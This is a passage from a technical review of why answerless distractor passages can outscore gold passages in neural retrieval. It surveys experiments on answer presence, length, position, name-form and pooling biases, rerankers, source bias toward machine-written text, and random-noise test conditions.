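There is no need to rebuild the index to find where the distractor would rank. Its position is one more than the number of real passages that outscore it. Each question needs its own threshold, because dot products are not comparable between questions. These invented scores show how the step works for two candidates:

| Retriever | Top real passage | Tenth real passage | Candidate A | Candidate B |
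|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 21.0 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 25.3 |
| Dense retriever | 1.42 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| Reranker | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.95 |

Either of the first two retrievers would pass Candidate A to the model, but a reranker would remove it, so it belongs in a test of systems without reranking. Candidate B scores higher than every real passage on all three measures and needs to be read again. It may contain the answer in a form that the checks missed, or it may repeat the question's wording more than real text would. Some retrievers also score machine-written text higher because of its style.

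Choosing at random among the candidates that pass avoids the inflated scores that come from Wu and colleagues' best-of-three rule. The builder should also report how many questions lost all their candidates, and at which step. Losses at the scoring step will probably be heavier for well-covered subjects than for obscure ones, because ten real passages already compete for the places.

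## Why a passage without the answer can score as high as one with it

Distractors can match the scores of real top results, as Wu and colleagues measured for their related information, because of what a similarity score compares. The argument has four steps:

1. A question names a subject and a relation but not the object, which is the answer.
2. A passage's similarity score rises with how much it has in common with the question.
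3. A passage can share both the subject and the relation with the question and still lack the object.
4. The object therefore has to add something of its own to the gold passage's score, and what it adds is often small.

The first step holds for PopQA and EntityQuestions because their question templates leave out the object. It fails for questions that offer options, such as whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, because those questions contain the answer.

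The invented sentence "Julius Erving seldom returned to the city where he was born" contains every informative word of the question "In what city was Julius Erving born?" but names no city. The sentence "Erving is a native New Yorker" answers the question but shares only his surname with it. BM25 would rank the first sentence above the second.

With BM25, the fourth step follows from the formula, which adds nothing to a passage's score for words that aren't in the question. The step has to be tested by experiment for a dense retriever, because contrastive training on questions and gold passages may lead an encoder to embed "where" questions near passages that name places.

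Let A be the amount that the answer adds to the gold passage's score, and B the distractor's lead on everything else. Then

$$s(q,p^{+})-s(q,p)=A-B$$

where p⁺ is the gold passage and p the distractor. In the toy example from the first section, A was 0.15 and B was 0.11, so the gold passage won by 0.04. The argument does not require A to be zero. It requires only that B is often larger.

### What the answer adds

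Fayyaz and colleagues tested this with documents made from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles in which annotators marked subject-relation-object triples and the sentences that support them. They turned each relation into a question template, such as "Where was [subject] educated?", and kept questions for which a single sentence contained both the subject and the object. For each question, they rearranged sentences to make two documents that differed in a chosen way. Each test has 250 questions.

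They report paired t-statistics, which divide the average difference in score by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value beyond ±1.97 is statistically significant, and a value of about 16 means that the average difference equals one standard deviation of the differences. A large t therefore indicates a consistent preference, but it doesn't measure the preference in score points, so nobody can read A or B directly from these results.

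The test of answer presence uses two documents that are identical except for their opening sentences. One opens with a sentence containing the answer, and the other opens with a different sentence about the same subject. For a question about the sister city of Leonessa, an Italian town, the first document opens with the fact that Leonessa is twinned with Gonesse in France, and the second opens with the province Leonessa is in.

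Two versions of Dragon, a dense retriever trained with several sources of supervision, favoured the document with the answer most strongly. The original Contriever had a negative t-statistic, so on average it scored the document without the answer higher. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to its training on unlabelled text. That explanation makes sense because the training mostly required Contriever to recognise a shared subject, and both documents are about Leonessa.

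Even the positive results probably overstate how much the answer itself raises the score. The sentence about Gonesse also states the relation, "is twinned with", which the replacement sentence lacks, so the test measures the combined effect of the relation and the object. A stricter control would keep the relation and drop only the object, as in "Leonessa has a sister city in France".

Fayyaz and colleagues used DecompX to split individual retriever scores into contributions from pairs of words, one from the question and one from the document. In their examples, matches on the subject's name contributed more than the answer did.

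### What can outweigh it

In four other tests, both documents contain the answer, so any consistent difference in score comes from something other than the answer's presence. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) reran these tests on six retrievers with 200 pairs each. The table gives the average absolute t-statistic for each feature. The figure for exact names is calculated from their overall average.

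| Feature | Document that tends to score higher | Document that tends to score lower | Average size of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The answer sentence alone | The same sentence followed by more of the article | 15.6 |
| Exact name | Uses the question's form, "Seyhun" | Uses a longer form, "Houshang Seyhoun" | 8.9 |
| Early position | Answer sentence first | Answer sentence last | 5.3 |
| Repetition | Two further sentences name the subject | Two further sentences do not | 5.2 |

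Results were statistically significant for 21 of the 24 combinations of retriever and feature. Fayyaz and colleagues had likewise found that brevity, exact names and early position were the most serious problems and that repetition was less serious.

All four features can increase B. A short passage about Erving's playing style is likely to start with his name, spell it as the question does and repeat it. His birthplace may come up only once, late in a passage about his parents. The distractor then scores higher on all four features, although none of them is related to where he was born.

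At least one of these preferences comes from the training data. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) describes an experiment that moved the relevant text to ten places within MS MARCO documents. Similarity peaked near the start, middle or end, depending on where the relevant text had been in the fine-tuning data. Training on evenly spread positions made the scores vary much less with position. This could explain why early position helps so much in ordinary retrievers, and suggests that better data could remove some of the effect. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) discusses such preferences as learned shortcuts, alongside some retrievers' tendency to favour machine-written text.

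### All the features at once

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the features in a single test. For the question "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", the document without the answer names the video game twice and then says that it received mixed reviews. The document with the answer begins with four sentences about Isa, a town in Nigeria, then says that Ubisoft published the game, and then repeats the four sentences about Isa.

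The table shows how often each retriever gave the higher score to the document with the answer. For comparison, the last column gives recall@10 on Natural Questions, the share of gold passages the retriever ranked in its top ten out of 2.7 million.

| Retriever | Preferred the document with the answer | Recall@10 on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.4% | 41% |
| RetroMAE, tuned on MS MARCO | 0.4% | 68% |
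| Contriever, tuned on MS MARCO | 0.8% | 71% |
| Dragon RoBERTa | 0.8% | 75% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% | 74% |
| COCO-DR, tuned on MS MARCO | 2.4% | 71% |
| ColBERTv2 | 7.6% | Not given |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% | Not given |

The best retriever succeeded on 20 of the 250 pairs. These percentages don't show how often retrievers fail in a real collection, because both documents are artificial. The shorter one repeats its title, and only one sentence in nine of the longer one is about the game, which no ordinary way of splitting an encyclopedia would produce. Retrievers that failed on about 99% of these pairs still found most gold passages in an ordinary search. The test does show that a passage without the answer can outscore one with it for almost any question if someone arranges the text to that end.

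When Fayyaz and colleagues gave the artificial document a sentence that wrongly named Electronic Arts as the publisher, five of the six retrievers they tested still scored it higher in every pair.

If part of the trouble is that the question lacks the answer, adding a likely answer should help. Goyal and colleagues tried changing the question instead, including with HyDE, in which a language model writes a hypothetical passage that answers the question and the retriever searches with that passage's embedding. On the combined test, HyDE raised the share of correct choices from 2.0% to 20.0% for COCO-DR, from 0.8% to 4.0% for Contriever and from 0 to 2.8% for RetroMAE. Rewording the question without adding an answer left all three below 4%.

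This is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because a hypothetical passage is also longer than a question, and the extra length may explain some of the gain. The highest score, 26.0% for COCO-DR, came from a language model that was further trained on the article containing the answer. A live system couldn't do this because the right article isn't known before the search.

### When the encoder already favours an answer

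A question's embedding can reflect the answer even when the question doesn't contain the answer's words. Most encoders start out as language models, which learn many facts from their training text. An encoder that associates Erving with New York could place a question about Erving near passages that mention New York. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, call this search-by-answer bias and found it in all eight retrievers they tested.

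They began with triples such as (Mukul Roy, country of citizenship, India) and picked a false object that occurs with the same relation, here Bulgaria. Before doing any retrieval, they measured how strongly the encoder's language model favoured the true object when completing "Mukul Roy is a citizen of":

$$x=\log p(\text{India})-\log p(\text{Bulgaria})$$

They then scored two one-sentence passages against the question. One says that Roy has citizenship in India, and the other says that Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria. The subject, relation and wording are otherwise identical, so B is close to zero and almost all of the difference in score comes from the object. They tested each retriever on 1,000 such pairs.

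The larger x was, the further the true passage tended to outscore the false one. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.52, so x accounts for about 4% to 27% of the variation in the score difference. A second test compared a passage that has the right relation but the false object, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", with one that has the true object but the wrong relation, "Mukul Roy died in India". The table shows results for five of the eight retrievers.

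| Retriever | Correlation with x, same relation | Preferred the true object, same relation | Preferred the true object despite the wrong relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 65.0% |

The rate in the last column depends heavily on the relation. For birthplace questions, it ranged from 4% to 64% across the retrievers with enough examples. For questions about a product's manufacturer, it ranged from 64% to 100%, but one of the substitute statements for that relation is that the company owns the product, which is close to saying that the company made it.

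The Contriever result is compatible with the earlier one, in which the original Contriever scored the sentence without the answer higher, because the two tests measure different things. Avigad and colleagues change only the object, so even a small A decides the outcome. Fayyaz and colleagues replace a whole sentence, so B varies too. An answer can raise the score by less than an ordinary change of sentence lowers it.

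The preference seems to come from the language model the retriever is built on. When Avigad and colleagues calculated x using the language model from before retrieval training, the correlations remained positive for every retriever. They can't tell whether the model has stored Roy's citizenship or merely associates an Indian name with India, but either would move the score in the same direction.

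The percentages are also limited to short template sentences and to pairs where the language model favoured the true object and both objects were single tokens. To check natural text, they used QAMPARI, a set of questions with several correct answers each. All eight retrievers ranked evidence for answers that the language model rated as likely above evidence for equally correct answers that it rated as unlikely. Part of that difference could come from the collection, because well-known answers may also have more passages or clearer ones.

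### Well-known and obscure answers

None of these experiments compared gold passages with answerless distractors across famous and obscure answers, so what follows is an inference. If the encoder already favours the right answer, the gold passage scores higher for containing it. This advantage is small when the answer is obscure, so a distractor loses little by lacking the answer.

In the toy vectors, the question had a weight of 0.3 on the answer axis. Suppose this weight, w, grows with how strongly the encoder favours New York City. The gold passage then scores 0.81 + 0.5w, while the distractor stays at 0.92 because it has no weight on that axis.

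| How strongly the encoder favours the answer | w | Gold passage | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly | 0.6 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| As in the first section | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Hardly at all | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The two passages tie at w = 0.22. Below that, the distractor ranks first, although neither passage has changed.

Distractors should therefore outrank gold passages more often when the answer is obscure. This is consistent with Sciavolino and colleagues' finding that dense retrievers do worst on questions about uncommon subjects, but that may also happen because the encoder represents uncommon names poorly. A more direct test would be to sort questions by x and compare the score gap between gold passages and distractors in each group.

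The bias probably also affects which distractors remain after an answer filter. A string match removes any passage that names New York City, even incidentally, so the remaining distractors have to score highly without the bonus for naming it.

A distractor may get the bonus itself if it names an outdated answer that the language model learned. Avigad and colleagues mention stale answers as a likely consequence of the bias. For questions about current office holders or records, a passage with the outdated name could have an advantage over the gold passage, especially if the new name appeared after the encoder's training.

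### One vector for a whole passage

Dense retrievers also compress each passage into one embedding, which can reduce the answer's effect on the passage's score. When a passage makes five points and only one answers the question, the embedding has to represent all five. Fayyaz and colleagues call this a "pollution effect" and suggest that it causes the preference for short documents.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, worked out the size of the effect for simple averaging. Take k sentence embeddings of length one and average them. Let C_pair be the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between two sentences, and C_mean the average cosine distance between a sentence and the pooled embedding. Then

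$$C_{\text{mean}}=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

The more subjects a passage covers, the less its embedding resembles that of any one of its sentences, including the one with the answer. For five sentences whose embeddings are an average distance of 0.4 apart, the average cosine similarity between a sentence and the whole passage is 0.82. When the average distance is 0.8, the similarity falls to 0.60.

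The formula is only approximate for real encoders. To check it, the same team joined groups of ten sentences from scientific papers and encoded each group as a single text. The two distances still rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

Averaging helps explain the collapse in the combined test. Suppose the sentence about Ubisoft would score 1.2 alone and each sentence about Isa would score 0.3 (invented figures). The Ubisoft sentence and eight sentences about Isa would then average 0.4. A document that mentions only the game could easily score higher without containing the answer.

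In an ordinary collection, the distractor is compressed in the same way, so dilution helps the distractor only if the gold passage is more varied. This is likely when the gold passage mentions the answer only in passing. For example, a passage that mentions Erving's birthplace while describing his parents, his school and his sister has more varied sentences than one that describes a single game.

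Other ways of pooling don't avoid the problem. Four of the six main retrievers that Fayyaz and colleagues tested use the vector of a marker token at the start of the text instead of an average, and all four did badly on the combined test. *LMK > CLS* (2026) compares the two methods on the same encoder. On short texts, the marker token averaged 45.2 points out of 100 and the mean averaged 44.3. On long texts, the mean did better, 44.9 to 37.2. The choice of pooling therefore probably makes little difference for passages of about 100 words.

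Keeping more than one vector per document helps with dilution. *SkillRep* (2026) reports that, in searches of documents describing skills for AI agents, a retriever with one vector per document lost accuracy as the gold document became more diluted. BM25 did not lose accuracy, and neither did the same encoder when it embedded each section separately and scored each document by its best section. This supports cutting a collection into short passages, but a short passage can still mix several facts.

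Compression is only part of the explanation. ColBERTv2 keeps a vector for every token and matches them individually, yet it scored the document with the answer higher in only 7.6% of pairs. This kind of matching can still give a higher score to a passage that matches the subject's name perfectly but lacks the object.

More generally, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the embedding dimension limits how many different top-k results a single-vector retriever can return. For some combinations of passages, no question embedding can put exactly those passages at the top. This guarantees that some rankings will be wrong, but it doesn't predict that passages without the answer will be the ones ranked too high.

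### Newer embedding models

Larger and newer embedding models are better at finding the right subject, but the best controlled evidence, which comes from tables rather than prose, suggests that they have improved little at telling near-identical texts apart. In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) made each group of tables from one source table, and only one table in each group can answer a given question. They tested seven embedding models on 209 questions and 637 tables.

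In one example, the question is which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks late in the third quarter of 2023. The table with the answer scores 0.88, but a table covering other periods scores 0.89 because it contains "14 days", which closely resembles "two weeks".

The strongest model ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of questions, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%. So when it found the right group, it picked the right table about 27% of the time. Choosing at random within the group would be right 22% of the time if sibling tables that lack a needed column are included, and 30% if they are excluded. Increasing model size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters only modestly improved the ability to tell siblings apart.

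Tian and colleagues also turned each row into a sentence, then cut it down to the details needed to answer the question. For one model, this cut lowered the share of questions with the right table in the top five from 80% to 70%. The result is compatible with the brevity effect, because Fayyaz and colleagues removed sentences that did not mention the subject, while this test removed details about it. In both cases, the text with a higher proportion of on-topic content scored higher, which is the second step of the argument.

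The models also did poorly at representing which value belongs to which row. When Tian and colleagues shuffled the values within each column, which kept all the words but made the facts wrong, one model's share of correct first choices fell only from 37% to 31%. An encoder with this weakness could have trouble distinguishing a passage in which Erving was born in New York and Bonaparte in Baltimore from one in which the cities are swapped.

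The sibling tables are deliberately harder than most real collections, but a smaller set of naturally occurring tables from a company gave similar results. One model found the right group for 94.8% of the 77 questions in that set but the right table for 14.3%. Prose may be easier, since a sentence states a fact more explicitly than a table cell does.

Training on such cases works, but the improvement doesn't carry over well. After training on sibling tables, the smallest Qwen3 embedding model ranked the right table first for 49.3% of questions in the constructed set, but for only 6.5% of questions on the company's tables.

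### Rerankers

Unlike an embedding model, a reranker can check whether a passage states the fact the question asks for. On the sibling tables, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reranker raised the share of correct first choices from 18.2% to 57.4%, using only the ten tables the embedding model had returned. The two models are the same size and started from the same weights, so the gain comes from their different design and training. When the reranker's first choice came from the right group, it was the right table 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the embedding model.

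Rerankers also help in less contrived searches. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, Tatar and Şener (2026) had two commercial systems judge whether each of 50 retrieved abstracts was relevant to a scientific claim. Reordering the abstracts by these judgments raised nDCG@10 on SciFact from 0.64 to 0.75 with one system and 0.78 with the other. nDCG@10 measures overall ranking quality, not how many of the demoted abstracts were distractors.

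Hagström and colleagues found that even a strong reranker can often fail when a distractor repeats the question's words. For 32% of their Natural Questions sample, at least one wrong passage had a BM25 score more than 0.5 above that of the best gold passage. The BGE reranker, one of the strongest they tested, ranked a gold passage first for 31% of these questions and 85% of the others. On DRUID, the figures were 24% and 85%. A reranker can therefore look accurate on average while failing on most questions that have a strong distractor.

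Artificial distractors can also rank highly after reranking. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) describes a test that mixed artificial passages with retrieved ones and reranked them with an older BGE model. Among 24 passages for medical questions, the gold passages had an average rank of 3.7, behind passages that conflicted with the evidence (2.2) and negated passages (1.8). The order was the same on the astronomy set, AstroQA, although a third kind of artificial passage ranked below the gold ones. A passage that conflicts with the evidence may well address the question directly, so ranking it highly is not necessarily a mistake about relevance.

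One response is to have the reranker score separately whether a passage answers the question. *From Topical Relevance to Answerability* (2026) describes a reranker with one output for relevance and another for answerability. The answerability output is trained on an entailment model's judgments. This separates answerability from the other features that make two texts similar.

Standard benchmarks may understate how much such models help. Benescu and de Jong found that the best language models ranked passages about as well as embedding models did on a set of real web queries. But they also examined 94 passages that GPT-5.1 had rated as relevant and the human assessors had not, and concluded that the assessors were wrong about 89 of them. Those passages answered the query without resembling it, which suggests that people who label passages quickly can also mistake similarity for relevance.

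## Whether machine-written text gets a higher score

Wu and colleagues found that related information scores about as high as the top Wikipedia passage, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the related paragraphs, while human editors wrote the Wikipedia passages. Part of the high score could come from the model's writing style. In that case, an editor's paragraph with the same content would rank lower, and the test would overstate how often a search returns such text.

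The effects of style and content on a passage's score are easy to confuse. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) reports that text generated by language models typically resembles the question more closely. GPT-4 Turbo had the question in its prompt, so it could keep every sentence on Erving and Baltimore. A person could write the same content, so a high score for that reason is not a flaw in the test, and the only concern is the part of the score that depends on who wrote the text.

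### Measuring source bias

Source bias is the tendency of some retrievers to score machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) named it in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2 rewrite every passage in two collections, SciFact and a set of 109,739 Wikipedia passages for Natural Questions. They gave the model only the passage and no question, so it couldn't tailor the text to a search. Human judges compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was machine-written, and rated the two versions equally relevant in at least 98% of cases.

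Both versions go into one collection, and the retriever searches it. Dai and colleagues score the same ranking twice with nDCG, once counting only the human gold passages as relevant (H) and once counting only their rewrites (M). They report the difference as a percentage of the average:

$$\text{Relative }\Delta=\frac{H-M}{\tfrac12(H+M)}\times 100\%$$

The table shows this measure for the top result. Negative values mean the machine versions rank higher. On SciFact, Contriever ranked a human-written gold passage first for 24% of claims and a machine-rewritten one first for 31%, which gives −25.5%.

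| System | SciFact | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | +23.9% | +16.5% |
| ANCE | −47.0% | −26.9% |
| TAS-B (dense retriever) | −45.3% | −7.1% |
| Contriever, tuned on MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| MiniLM (reranker) | −42.2% | Not given |
| monoT5 (reranker) | −67.3% | Not given |

BM25 no longer scored human text higher on SciFact when ChatGPT did the rewriting. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also reports that the preferences of word-matching retrievers vary.

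The percentages look large partly because each rewritten passage is ranked against its own near-copy. The two versions have almost the same score, so a tiny bonus for style decides which comes first. Contriever's figure on SciFact shrinks from −25.5% to −5.5% when measured over the top five results. A written distractor is ranked mostly against passages on other subjects, whose scores differ more, so the same bonus would move it less.

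### Predictable text

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, argue that retrievers overrate text that is easy to predict. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

$$\text{PPL}(d)=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid \text{context})\right)$$

Here n is the number of tokens in text d, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Language models generate likely words, so their text usually has lower perplexity than human text.

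Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures to vary their perplexity while keeping their meaning. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures gave lower average perplexity and higher average scores from ANCE. The correlation between the two averages was stronger than −0.8 on all three collections. Because these correlations are between averages, they don't show how well perplexity predicts which of two passages scores higher.

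Wang and colleagues also used a two-stage regression, which first predicts perplexity from a passage's source, human or machine, and then predicts the retriever's score from that predicted perplexity. Ten of the 18 combinations of retriever and collection showed a significant negative effect. With only two sources, the estimate comes down to a simple ratio:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{\text{average machine score}-\text{average human score}}{\text{average machine perplexity}-\text{average human perplexity}}$$

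The method assumes that a text's source affects its score only through perplexity. If machine-written text also scores higher because it is tidier or more specific, the ratio includes those effects in its estimate of perplexity's effect. The regression therefore confirms that a source bias exists but doesn't establish its cause.

They argue that retrieval training and language-model training move a passage's embedding in related directions, so a change that makes the text more predictable also raises its relevance score. They derive this for mean pooling under strong simplifications, such as a linear output layer. The argument implies that a retriever inherits the bias from the language model it was built from.

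### Before and after tuning

All six retrievers in that experiment had already had supervised tuning. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, by Xion and Nejdl, compares retrievers before and after such tuning, using Dai and colleagues' rewritten collections. The original Contriever ranked human text higher, with a Relative Δ of +19.9% on SciFact and +17.7% on Natural Questions. The version tuned on MS MARCO, which is the one in the table above, ranked machine-written text higher, at −25.5% and −22.6%.

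Tuning on MS MARCO shifted retrievers towards machine text less consistently than Xion and Nejdl conclude. Seven of the eight tuned results favour machine text, but in three of the eight, tuning reduced a very strong preference for machine text or turned it into a slight preference for human text. Some of the tuning runs also damaged the retrievers. One model ranked a gold passage, whether human- or machine-written, first for 47% of SciFact claims before tuning and for 9% afterwards. The Contriever comparison is better evidence because it uses public versions that both work well.

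They measured perplexity using the retriever's own encoder with BERT's word-prediction layer attached, then checked whether the lower-perplexity version in each pair also got the higher score. On SciFact, it did in 42.2% of pairs with the original Contriever and 46.1% with the tuned one, where chance would be 50%. The tuned Contriever favours machine text on SciFact, so its own perplexity can't have been reliably lower for the machine versions. Perplexity may not be the cause, or it may only be that BERT's prediction layer no longer fits an encoder that has since had other training.

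### What relevance labels teach

Supervised tuning could create the preference through its relevance labels. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, point out that passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to reward the style of passages labelled relevant will also reward machine text.

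Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on 14 question sets from *Cocktail* (Dai, 2024), a benchmark of human passages and machine rewrites. Their measure is the human share of the top five results minus the machine share, with higher ranks counting more, so it runs from −1 (all machine) to +1 (all human). The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels ranked machine text higher on every set. Retrievers trained without labels gave mixed results, based on averages over the 14 sets calculated from the paper's data, until Huang and colleagues tuned them on MS MARCO.

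| Retriever | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| E5 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| SimCSE | +0.17 | −0.09 |

To test the mechanism, they trained retrievers that differed only in their negatives. With one mined hard negative per question, the average was −0.109. It was −0.023 when the negatives came only from passages labelled relevant to other questions, which gave positives and negatives the same style. BM25 hard negatives chosen from those labelled passages also gave −0.023, so the preference comes from the style of the negatives rather than their difficulty.

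Length, too, explains only part of the preference for machine-written text. Most of the rewrites in the benchmark are shorter than the originals, and dense retrievers favour short passages. When Huang and colleagues made the machine versions longer than the human ones, the preference weakened but mostly remained.

Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) show in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* that retrievers easily pick up such a cue. They put the string "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant training passages and 10% of the others. After training, the retrievers had more trouble finding relevant passages that lacked the string, even though it did not indicate relevance in the test. Real labels seem to contain similar cues. Three widely used dense retrievers found relevant passages more easily if they resembled the kind that annotators tend to label, typically a comprehensive,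 self-contained summary of a mainstream topic.

### Where the explanations conflict

The explanations imply different things about a retriever trained without labels, such as the original Contriever.

| Source | Main cause of the preference | Expected without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Predictable text, through the underlying language model | Prefers machine text |
| Xion and Nejdl | Supervised tuning, depending on the data | Varies by collection and training method |
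| Huang and colleagues | Style differences between positives and negatives | No consistent preference |

The results are evidence against an inherited preference for machine text. SimCSE favoured human text on 13 of the 14 sets before tuning, and the original Contriever did so on both of Xion and Nejdl's collections. Huang and colleagues' explanation, a lack of style differences in training, is also incomplete. It doesn't explain why the original Contriever had strong preferences in both directions, from +0.280 on MS MARCO to −0.273 on HotpotQA.

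The disagreement about perplexity is partly about the size of its effect. Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between a passage's perplexity and its score across 57.6 million question-passage pairs. An effect this weak could appear clearly in averages, as in Wang and colleagues' temperature experiment, and still be almost useless for predicting which of two passages scores higher.

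The results conflict most on Natural Questions. Xion and Nejdl tuned four retrievers on its human passages, and all four then scored human text higher, with Contriever at +96.4%. Huang and colleagues tested a version of DPR trained only on Natural Questions, and it scored machine text higher on all 14 sets, averaging −0.263. One likely reason is that Xion and Nejdl tuned and tested on the same collection, so their retrievers may have learned the wording of particular human passages. When they tuned Contriever on the rewritten passages instead, its result moved to −49.7%, which fits that explanation.

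Across the experiments, supervised tuning is the best-supported cause, at least for MS MARCO, with predictability a minor part of what retrievers learn to favor from the relevance labels. Huang and colleagues call these labels a plausible contributor but not the sole cause.

### The effect on written distractors

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the direction of the bias depends on which version of Contriever computed the scores. The tuned version would probably raise the scores of GPT-4 Turbo's paragraphs. The original might lower them, but its bias is hard to predict even for Wikipedia text, since it scored human-written passages higher on Natural Questions and machine-written passages higher on HotpotQA.

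The bonus is probably small for the tuned version. In Wang and colleagues' regression, each additional unit of perplexity lowered its score by 0.02 on web queries, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.05 on COVID-19 research. If they measured perplexity on a logarithmic scale, as Dai and colleagues did, one unit is nearly a threefold difference. Rewriting changed average perplexity by less than a factor of two in all of Huang and colleagues' collections, so the machine versions would gain less than 0.05 on average, whatever feature of their style caused the gain. By comparison, the scores in Wu and colleagues' EntityQuestions plot span about a full point. A bonus of that size could put a distractor ahead of a passage with a similar score but would rarely move an off-topic one into the top ten.

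However, rewriting experiments may miss one advantage of GPT-4 Turbo's paragraphs, which is that they are self-contained. A Wikipedia passage can begin in the middle of a thought, as the one on Bonaparte does. Valentini and colleagues' results suggest that tuned retrievers would favour the self-contained paragraph.

Reranker scores need more caution because, in Dai and colleagues' experiment, monoT5 preferred machine text more strongly than any first-stage retriever did. When a machine-written distractor passes a reranker's threshold, style may therefore account for more of its score. BM25 is a useful cross-check because it isn't trained on labels and showed no consistent preference for machine text.

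### Rewriting both kinds of passage

A direct control would have one language model rewrite both the gold passages and the distractors, without showing it the questions. Let G be a gold passage, D a written distractor, and G′ and D′ their rewritten versions. The distractor's advantage from style is the change in its lead over the gold passage:

$$\text{style advantage}=\big[s(q,D)-s(q,G)\big]-\big[s(q,D')-s(q,G')\big]$$

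Suppose D scores 1.25 and G scores 1.20 before rewriting, and 1.25 and 1.23 afterwards (invented figures). The distractor's lead falls from 0.05 to 0.02, so style accounted for 0.03 of it. D needs rewriting even though a machine wrote it, because rewriting may shorten or smooth a text, and both passages should go through the same change.

The top Wikipedia passages should go through the same procedure, since Wu and colleagues used them for comparison. The rewritten texts should also be checked to confirm that the gold passage still contains the answer, the distractor still lacks it, and names and lengths stay close to the originals. Running both versions of Contriever would show whether the tuned one raises the scores of machine-written text in a way the original doesn't.

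None of the studies cited here has done this. The closest is a preliminary test by Dai and colleagues, who searched the human-written collection and the fully rewritten one separately. After rewriting, the tuned Contriever's nDCG@1 rose from 54.0 to 55.7 on SciFact and fell from 58.2 to 57.1 on Natural Questions, so the gold passages' overall lead barely changed. But the gold passages were ranked against ordinary passages rather than distractors written to match the question, and the test recorded only ranks, not the gaps between scores.

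## How random text differs as a test condition

Adding ten distractors to a prompt makes it longer and more misleading, so a drop in accuracy could come from either change. Researchers often try to separate the two effects by comparing distractors with random noise. But they use "random noise" for several kinds of text, which differ in how easily a model can ignore them and whether a search could return them.

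### Kinds of random text

| Text | Where it comes from | Would a retriever return it for this question? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated filler | A few stock sentences, such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue", copied until the prompt is full | No, since no real collection consists of it |
| Arbitrary passages | Random draws from an encyclopedia | Almost never, if the collection is large |
| Unrelated chat | Logs of other people's conversations with a chatbot | No, but it can reach the prompt as earlier conversation |
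| Borrowed distractors | Text that a search found for other questions | Rarely, unless two questions share a subject |

A passage drawn at random from 21 million Wikipedia passages has about a one in two million chance of being in the top ten for a given question. A prompt full of random passages therefore doesn't reproduce any failure of a working search over Wikipedia. Such a prompt is more realistic for a small collection such as a repair manual, where the top ten results will include unrelated pages.

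Wu and colleagues' "unrelated" passages are most like borrowed distractors, except that they are also selected for their high scores on the present question.

### When noise seemed to help

Much of the interest in random text as a test condition comes from a surprising result in *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024). The study gave four small language models the gold passage for each of 10,000 Natural Questions items, then added either random Wikipedia passages or distractors that Contriever ranked highly. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or NO-RES if no document contained one, and the program cut replies off at 15 tokens. A reply counted as correct if it contained one of the listed answers.

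The table shows accuracy when the gold passage came last, next to the question.

| Model | Gold passage alone | With 8 random passages | With 8 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 56.4% | 56.1% | 37.5% |
| MPT (7B) | 21.5% | 29.1% | 19.4% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 44.4% | 42.6% | 34.2% |
| Falcon (7B) | 43.3% | 37.0% | 24.2% |

Random passages harmed every model less than distractors did, but only MPT clearly gained from them. Llama 2's score fell to 48.6% with one random passage, then rose to 58.6% with 14. The position of the gold passage also mattered, and Llama 2 scored 34.7% when it came first, with 18 random passages between it and the question.

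The 35% gain that drew the most attention comes from a different experiment, in which the prompt was not guaranteed to contain a gold passage. Given four passages retrieved by Contriever, Llama 2 answered 18.7% of the test questions correctly, and adding 15 random passages raised this to 25.3%. Reddit posts and nonsense sentences made of random words raised accuracy more than Wikipedia passages did.

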